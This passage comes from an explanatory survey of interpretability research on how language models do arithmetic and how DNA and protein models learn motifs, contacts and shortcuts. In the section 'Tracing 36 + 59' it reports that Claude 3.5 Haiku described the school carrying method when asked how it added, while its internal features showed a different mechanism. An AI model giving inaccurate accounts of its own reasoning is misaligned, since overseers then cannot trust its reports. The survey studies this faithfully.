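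Still, all these networks learned modular addition in the sense their makers cared about, which was getting the right answers. There are only 3,481 pairs of numbers modulo 59, so researchers can check every one without knowing the algorithm. Knowing it helps in other ways, such as predicting which pairs a damaged network would get wrong first.

### Narrow rules in language models

Sums in ordinary addition can be arbitrarily large, and language models learn to add from text that is mostly about other things. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models answer problems such as 226 − 68 in one step, without written working. They found that a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where later layers compute the answer.

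Researchers tested whether they had found the components Llama 3 8B uses for arithmetic by replacing the activations of all the others with averages. The remaining circuit scored 0.96 for how strongly it favoured the right answer, on a scale from 0 (every component averaged) to 1 (the whole model). It needed only about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, to score highly.

Many of these neurons followed simple rules. One was active in subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of all the numbers in that range. Others were active when, for example, a number was even. Several weak rules together can single out one answer. If one rule raises the scores of numbers from 150 to 180, another raises those from 140 to 165, and a third raises those ending in 8, only 158 is raised by all three.

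Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one such rule. Switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy, which started at 95%, by an average of 29 percentage points on problems where the rule applied and by less on other problems. The problems the model got wrong matched more of these neurons than the ones it got right, so a shortage of rules did not cause its mistakes. But on the problems it got wrong, the neurons gave slightly less total support to the correct answer.

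The 96% measures how much of the model's behaviour the chosen components can produce, regardless of how they produce it. The 91% is a share of neurons, and a neuron could qualify if its activity overlapped with a rule by just over 60%. Neither figure shows that the rules explain that much of the model's arithmetic.

The researchers also examined earlier versions of another model, Pythia-6.9B. Its rules developed gradually, and they were already the main source of correct answers in the earliest version that was good at arithmetic. The researchers found no sign of the sudden switch between methods that occurs in grokking.

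### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, reached a different conclusion about some of the same models. They tested models on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%.

"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" reports that, in the models it studied, the activations for a number a follow a helix, a curve that goes around a circle while moving along a line. The helix combines a itself with cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for periods T of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The period of 10 tracks the last digit, and the period of 2 tracks whether the number is even.

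"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" tested whether GPT-J uses the helix by giving it a sum with the wrong first number, then replacing that number's activations with the helix values for the right one. This raised the right answer's score by 7.21. Copying the real activations for the right number raised it by 8.34, and using a polynomial with as many terms as the helix raised it by only 3.09. The helix therefore captures most of the information that GPT-J uses for addition. It worked less well for some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5.

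Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models combine the two helices into a helix for a + b, much as the clock algorithm adds angles. They described the inputs to GPT-J's most important neurons with formulas based on the helix. Replacing the real values with the formulas' values preserved about 75% of the performance. However, they could not isolate the addition itself, the step that combines the two helices. They also accept that the clock algorithm may be only one of several methods the models use.

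The two accounts overlap more than their titles suggest. A neuron that responds whenever a sum ends in 5 fits one of Nikankin and colleagues' rules and also fits a wave with a period of 10. Nikankin and colleagues argue that such waves are only part of the mechanism. The accounts differ mainly on whether the pieces form one algorithm, which evidence about the missing step would settle.

### Tracing 36 + 59

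In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They trained a second network to reproduce the output of the model's neurons using 30 million features, only a few of which are active at a time. They then mapped how the active features affected one another and the answer.

The map had two main paths. One estimated the size of the sum. In this path, a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 led to a feature for sums near 92. The other path worked out the last digit exactly, using a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Together they gave 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

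When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. The map for this conversation contained the same features as before and did not show this method. Lindsey and colleagues explain that the model learned to add through one process and learned to explain addition through another, by imitating explanations in its training data. The model's explanation was partly right, since the model did use a stored result for 6 + 9. The map also comes from an imperfect copy of the model, so the model could still use a step that is missing from the map. But nothing in the map supports the carrying step, so the explanation is poor evidence of how the model adds.

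The feature for 6 + 9 was also active in very different texts. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helped predict the year. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 came out in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. The model can therefore apply a narrow rule for addition in different kinds of text.

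Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, which covered many subjects. Even in those cases, it captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

### Adding months

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) examines how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. It does not move six places around a circle, even though it represents the months in one.

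The researchers showed this by copying activations between prompts. Activations from the question about August made the model answer 14 to an unrelated addition problem, and activations from "6 + 8 =" made it answer February to an unrelated question about months. When activations from month questions were copied into addition problems, the model gave the expected sum more than 60% of the time, counting answers that were 100 too high, and never answered with a month. The same 28 neurons in one layer did the addition for numbers, months, weekdays and hours. They fell into groups, each handling a different period, such as 2, 5 or 10. These groups fit both earlier accounts, since each neuron has a narrow role and the roles follow the periods of the helix.

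This result also helps explain the model's errors. For questions such as which month comes twenty months after October, the model often answered wrongly even though it had calculated the correct sum, 30. It had trouble converting the sum to a month. A probe that found the circle of months would have suggested the wrong algorithm and the wrong explanation for these errors.

### Whether narrow rules amount to addition

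Nikankin and colleagues contrast arithmetic with board games, where a collection of local rules can be enough to predict legal moves, as it may be in Othello-GPT. Rules about particular ranges of numbers are unlikely to cover every possible sum. Addition works the same way for numbers of any size, and by that standard a model that relies on such rules has missed the intended pattern.

The school method of addition also relies on memorised facts, the sums of single digits, but it works for numbers of any length because it uses the same facts for every column. The method in Claude 3.5 Haiku can also always be correct within its range. This happens if its estimate is never more than 4 away from the true sum, because only one number that close to the estimate has the correct last digit. Larger sums are harder because the estimate would still have to be within 4, even for a sum of around a million,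 or the model would need further rules for the other digits.

So whether a model has learned the intended pattern depends on which sums its makers had in mind. A model that gets every two-digit sum right has learned two-digit addition, whatever its method. Testing it on longer numbers would show whether it has learned more. The experiments described here can't show this, because they used small or older models, mostly with numbers short enough to be a single token, and required the models to answer without written working. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* notes that models which read numbers one digit at a time might work differently.

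### Beyond small networks

Some findings from small networks carry over to slightly harder tasks, but others depend on the details of training or the format of the problem. *Assign and Add* (2026) trained a model to add numbers that were sometimes hidden behind variables, and found the same waves in its neurons as in the clock algorithm. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that periodic patterns in number representations are universal in language models. In models trained only on addition, however, whether these patterns appear depends on how the text is split into tokens, and sometimes on the training procedure. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) cites work in which a circuit found for plain sums did not account for word problems or code.

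Nanda and colleagues needed a great deal of manual work to explain one small network, and they think larger models will require automated methods. A complete explanation is most valuable when there are too many inputs to test, as with addition of long numbers. There are about 10²⁰ pairs of numbers with up to ten digits. In *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) explained how a one-layer transformer adds long numbers, calculating each digit separately, and identified a rare kind of problem on which it did badly. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) then trained a transformer for the same task and verified its whole algorithm, including the rare cases.

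## Models of DNA and protein sequences

Biologists know only some of the rules behind DNA and protein sequences, so they cannot always check what a network has learned against known rules, as they could check a network that adds numbers against arithmetic. If a tool finds an unfamiliar pattern in a network trained on these sequences, the pattern could come from undiscovered biology, from how laboratories collected the data, or from a flaw in the tool.

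DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical unit, called bases: A, C, G and T. Proteins called transcription factors bind to DNA and help switch genes on or off. Each one binds more strongly to certain short sequences, called motifs. Proteins are chains of 20 kinds of amino acid, and most fold into a particular shape. Two amino acids form a contact if they are close together in that shape, even if they are far apart along the chain.

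### Finding motifs with BPNet

In *Base-resolution models of transcription factor binding reveal soft motif syntax* (2021), Avsec, Weilert and colleagues trained a network called BPNet to predict where four transcription factors (Oct4, Sox2, Nanog and Klf4) bind in mouse embryonic stem cells. They measured binding at single-base resolution and selected 147,974 regions, each 1,000 bases long, where it was strong. BPNet predicts the total binding signal and its distribution over the bases from a region's sequence. It is a convolutional network, which applies the same small pattern detectors at every position. Its first detectors each cover 25 bases, and nine further layers combine their outputs over increasing distances.

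Laboratory methods leave their own traces in the data, much as hospitals left markers in X-rays. Avsec and colleagues measured these traces in a control experiment and gave the results to the network through a separate path:

prediction = f(sequence) + g(control)

The term g is zero wherever the control signal is zero. Because g can account for the traces, learning them in f as well would do little to reduce the training loss. This approach protects only against biases that the control experiment detects.

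On three chromosomes kept out of training, BPNet located strong binding about as accurately as a repeat of the experiment did. It predicted the total signal less accurately than a repeat did (a rank correlation of 0.62, compared with 0.94 between repeats). The total signal may depend on more than the 1,000 bases the model receives.

The researchers then scored each base with DeepLIFT, an attribution method that, like integrated gradients, measures contributions relative to a reference input. A second program collected short stretches with high scores, aligned them and grouped similar ones into 51 motifs.

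Eighteen of these motifs were suspicious because the instances of each one were nearly identical over more than 40 bases. Most overlapped known repeats, mainly the remains of ancient viruses that had copied themselves around the genome. Copies of a repeat share their letters because they descend from the same sequence, whether or not those letters affect binding. Counting common letters would therefore have highlighted the whole repeat, while the average attribution scores highlighted only the shorter parts that affected BPNet's predictions.

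The other 33 looked like ordinary binding motifs, including several well-known ones. Two belonged to Zic3 and Esrrb, transcription factors that the researchers had not measured. They then ran binding experiments on both proteins, which confirmed the motifs.

### Spacing rules and edited cells

Avsec and colleagues also used BPNet to simulate experiments on how motifs affect each other. They inserted motif A into random DNA and recorded the height of the predicted binding peak, h_A. They then added motif B at a distance d and recorded the new height, h_AB. If the peak rises from 10 to 15, the ratio h_AB/h_A is 1.5, so B increases predicted binding at A by half.

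Predicted Nanog binding increased when a Sox2 motif or another Nanog motif was nearby, especially within 35 bases. The effect rose and fell periodically with distance, and the attribution scores around Nanog motifs repeated about every 10.5 bases. DNA makes one full twist every 10 to 11 bases, so motifs at the distances where the effect peaks lie on the same side of the DNA. A nearby Nanog motif did not increase predicted Sox2 binding.

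Looking for common distances in the genome would have been misleading, because 83% of the most common 1% of distances between motifs came from viral repeats, whose copies inherited the same spacing. The 10.5-base periodicity is more credible because it appeared in five networks trained on different parts of the data, and the measured Nanog signal was also higher at the preferred distances. The measurements are stronger evidence than the agreement between networks, because networks trained on the same experiment can share the same errors.

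To test the predictions in living cells, the researchers chose a region with one Sox2 motif and one Nanog motif and used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to change two bases in one motif or the other. They measured binding in three separately derived cell lines for each edit.

| Edited motif | Sox2 binding | Nanog binding |
|---|---|---|
| Sox2 | Lost at the motif | Almost lost near the Sox2 motif, reduced at the Nanog motif |
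| Nanog | No noticeable change | Lost at the motif, reduced nearby |

BPNet had predicted all four results, including the one-way influence. But the edits destroyed motifs without moving them, so they did not directly test the 10.5-base periodicity. Shifting one of two neighbouring motifs by about five bases, half a turn of the DNA helix, would test it directly.

A broader check used an earlier experiment in which researchers removed Oct4 or Sox2 from cells and recorded where the DNA became less accessible. The motif locations from BPNet matched these sites better than the locations from two older motif-finding programs did. The method is now in routine use. *JASPAR 2026*, a reference database, includes motifs for 240 human transcription factors from BPNet models, with quality checks against experiments done outside cells.

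### Protein contacts and coevolution

ESM-2 is a transformer that learned to fill in hidden amino acids in protein sequences. ESMFold, which is built on it, can predict a protein's shape from a single sequence, which raised the question of whether ESM-2 had learned the physics of folding. Older methods predict shape by comparing related proteins. When two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one can compensate for a mutation in the other, so the two tend to change together over evolution. *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs* (Zhang, Wayment-Steele et al., 2024) investigated whether ESM-2 had stored these coevolution statistics.

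They extracted contacts with a method called the categorical Jacobian. It changes the amino acid at each position i to each alternative a, and records how the model's score s for every amino acid b changes at every position j:

J(i, a, j, b) = s(j, b) after the change − s(j, b) before it

A protein of 100 amino acids requires 2,000 such runs. For each pair of positions, the method combines the 20 × 20 = 400 changes into one number, the square root of the sum of their squares. It then subtracts the amount expected from each position's overall sensitivity. The highest-scoring pairs are the predicted contacts.

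Zhang and colleagues tested this on 1,431 proteins. For a protein of length L, they checked the L/2 strongest predicted contacts between amino acids more than 24 positions apart. On average, 80% were real contacts, compared with 67% for a standard statistical model fitted to related sequences. A predictor trained on known contacts, with ESM-2's attention as input, reached 87%.

These scores show that ESM-2 encodes contacts, but they don't show how it learned them, because a model of folding physics would also link amino acids that touch. The evidence that ESM-2 did not learn physics comes partly from isoforms, alternative versions of a protein. In 18 known cases, the isoform lacks part of a folded region. One isoform of myoglobin lacks two of the protein's helices, which would leave water-repelling amino acids exposed, so it probably could not keep its usual shape. ESMFold still predicted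 nearly the same shape for the remaining part, with a typical deviation of 0.81 ångströms, less than the width of an atom. AlphaFold2, which uses related sequences as input, made the same kind of prediction. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has measured the shapes of these isoforms, so the predictions are implausible but not proven wrong.

ESM-2 also does better on proteins with many relatives in its training data, which physics alone would not explain.

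The researchers next tested how much of a protein must be visible for ESM-2 to predict its contacts. They hid everything except two segments of 11 amino acids that touch in the folded protein, then gradually revealed more. For segments close together in the chain, ESM-2 recovered half the contacts once about 16 neighbouring amino acids were visible on each side. Revealing neighbours was about three times as effective as revealing random positions. In one protein, the predicted contact was absent with 13 neighbours visible on each side and fully present with 14. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model predicts contacts by looking up pairs of local motifs and does not need to recognise the whole protein, though they do not rule out that it can.

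A rough calculation shows how many fewer parameters a network would need if it stored only some pairs. A protein of 256 amino acids has 32,640 pairs of positions. Storing 400 numbers for each pair in 20,000 protein families would take about 261 billion parameters. Storing them only for the pairs that touch, about 512 per protein, would take about 4 billion, close to the size at which ESM-2 stops improving much. This match is weak evidence at best, because networks don't store statistics in neat tables.

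The results are good evidence that ESM-2 relies heavily on coevolution, but it may also have some rough knowledge of physics. Whether coevolution counts as a shortcut depends on the use. It works for most natural proteins but is likely to fail for a truncated protein that evolution has not preserved. *Detecting and quantifying overparametrization in RNA language models with REDIAL* reports that the extraction method gives noisy results on RNA models.

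### Matching features to known biology

The categorical Jacobian detects only contacts. Simon and Zou (*InterPLM*, 2024) searched for a wider range of patterns by training sparse autoencoders on the smallest ESM-2 model, which turned the 320 activations in each layer into 10,240 features. They compared the features with 433 kinds of annotation in the protein database Swiss-Prot, such as binding sites and structural regions.

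Their score, F1, combines precision P (the share of a feature's active positions that have the annotation) and recall R (the share of the annotation that the feature finds):

F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

One feature was active at two positions in every tyrosine recombinase region in the test set and nowhere else. Its precision was 1, but these regions are hundreds of amino acids long, so its recall was 0.011 and its F1 about 0.02. Simon and Zou therefore counted a region as found if the feature was active anywhere in it, which raised both recall and F1 to 1.

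A feature counted as a match if its F1 exceeded 0.5 in two separate halves of the data. Up to 2,548 features per layer matched, covering up to 143 annotations, compared with at most 46 single neurons covering 15. Autoencoders trained on a control network with shuffled weights had hundreds of features for single amino acids but none that matched a Swiss-Prot annotation, so the matches depend on what ESM-2 learned. However, the scoring is generous, since a region counts as found if the feature is active at just one position in it. Both halves also came from the same random sample of proteins, so a feature that recognised a family of related proteins could match in both.

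Some apparent errors turned out to be gaps in the database. One feature was strongly active in a protein that lacked the expected label for a motif called a Nudix box, but another database listed that motif for the protein. Simon and Zou also proposed new binding sites, but said these needed further validation.

They also tested whether the model used some of its features. Three features were active where the amino acid glycine appears at every third position. Activating them at one glycine made the model more likely to predict another glycine three positions later, while activating features for glycine in general affected only the edited position. This is good causal evidence for a simple pattern, but they did not test most of the matched features this way.

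*Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) describes Evo 2, a DNA model trained on 9 trillion base pairs. Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2* applied a sparse autoencoder to one of the model's later layers and scored the features in the same way as InterPLM. Some features matched genes, RNA molecules and even helices in the proteins the DNA encodes. One matched prophages, which are viral DNA inserted into a bacterium's genome.

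*LAMBDA* (Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues, 2026) tested the prophage feature on 80 bacterial genomes with 386 verified prophages. The feature was active in the right places in some genomes but noisy in others. On a scale where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is chance, it scored 0.636, compared with 0.680 for a classifier trained on Evo 2's activations and about 0.79 for geNomad, a specialised program. A feature that looks convincing in a few well-studied genomes can therefore work less well in others.

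The models also flagged 305 regions that the reference data did not list as prophages. The researchers reviewed these by hand and judged 22 to be likely prophages and 92 to be possible ones. Many of the rest seemed to be other kinds of mobile DNA, which resemble prophages.

In none of these results did a laboratory experiment confirm a new biological pattern revealed by a feature. The closest cases are supported by another database or by expert review. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* likewise reports only candidate amino acids that may make small antibodies more heat-resistant.

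Researchers also tend to show the features that best match known biology. *Causal circuit tracing reveals distinct computational architectures in single-cell foundation models* warns that this makes a model look more interpretable than it is, and recommends reporting results for randomly chosen features as well.

### Related sequences and other shortcuts

Living things share ancestors, so a randomly chosen test set can contain near copies of the training sequences. If a test protein is 95% identical to one in the training set, a program that copies the label of the closest match will usually be right. To prevent this, researchers group similar sequences and put each group entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. They often enlarge the training data afterwards by adding related sequences, which can undo this precaution. *Developing SCL2205* reports that this created an average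 overlap of 5.2% with the test set.

The effect of such leakage varies. *mRNABench* states that random splits tend to exaggerate how well models generalise, but none of the three stricter splits it tested lowered scores on every task. *Training PBertKla on an Integrated Multi-Source Dataset with a Machine-Learning Layer* describes a model that predicts where cells attach a certain chemical group to proteins. Its AUC was 0.913 with a random split, 0.897 when no protein appeared in both the training and test sets, and 0.906 when similar sequences were kept in the same set. Testing on studies left out of training gave 0.903, so batch effects (differences between laboratories) do not explain its success either.

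DNA models can also rely on the overall mix of letters. *The Mechanistic Invariance Test* (Cheng and Zhang, 2026) tested five models on bacterial promoters, the sequences where a cell starts copying a gene. Helper sequences rich in A and T can rescue a weakened promoter, but only in the right place. The best model scored the rescued promoter higher than the weakened one in 63% of pairs. When the alternative contained the same letters with a helper in the wrong place, no model scored the correct version higher more than 52% of the time. In the three models tested further, raising the share of A and T consistently raised the probability the model assigned to the sequence. A scoring rule with about 100 parameters got 100% on the first comparison and 98% on the second.

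The small rule shows that the test can be solved, but the rule's designers had built in the biology that the models were supposed to learn from data. The test was also small, with at most 100 pairs per comparison. It used a one-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 instead of a larger one, and another of the five models, Caduceus, was trained mainly on human DNA. The results are reasonable evidence that these models use a shortcut, but weak support for Cheng and Zhang's broader claim that larger models make the problem worse.

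The probability a model gives a sequence is also an indirect measure of what the sequence does. *The Dark Regulome* (2026) compares how three models rank stretches of human DNA. Two language models ranked mobile repeats highest and had 76 of their top 100 stretches in common. Enformer, a model trained on laboratory measurements of gene activity, ranked known control regions highest, and none of its top 100 appeared in either language model's top 100. The language models may agree because repeats are easy to predict, so their agreement does not confirm that the repeats control genes.

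Simple baselines help reveal such problems. Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues cite studies in which DNA models did no better on most tasks than untrained networks or simple supervised models, and argue that the tasks were too easy. In their own test of telling viral from bacterial DNA, with similar sequences kept together, one model scored 0.979 after training and 0.418 with random weights. Shuffling the letters within each sequence reduced every model's score to 0.13 or less, so the mix of letters explained little of the success. Training taught these models something useful, but their size mattered less than the data. A model with 110 million parameters, trained on carefully selected bacterial DNA, scored 0.658 at finding prophages, almost as high as Evo 2, which has seven billion parameters.

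### What laboratory confirmation establishes

A laboratory experiment tests whether a pattern holds in cells, but not whether the network uses it. Avsec and colleagues tested both by changing the Sox2 motif in cells and in BPNet's input, and the results agreed.

The agreement does not show that BPNet relies only on real motifs. Suppose a network used the Sox2 motif in most regions but also predicted strong binding wherever it detected a certain viral repeat. Its predictions for edits in a region without that repeat would still be correct, so the experiment would miss the shortcut. Avsec and colleagues also chose a region that contained the patterns they wanted to test, so the results are weak evidence of how often BPNet is right elsewhere. Editing randomly chosen regions, including some where the network predicts no effect, would measure that.

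A motif that a network does not use can still be real. *Widespread low-affinity motifs enhance chromatin accessibility and regulatory potential in mESCs* trained one model on binding and another on DNA accessibility in the same kind of mouse cell. Only the binding model found the Nanog motif, possibly because Nanog has little effect on accessibility. Models of the same measurement can also differ in which motifs they find. *Refining sequence-to-activity models by increasing model resolution* compared two models of accessibility in immune cells and found 23 groups of motifs that the less detailed model missed more often.
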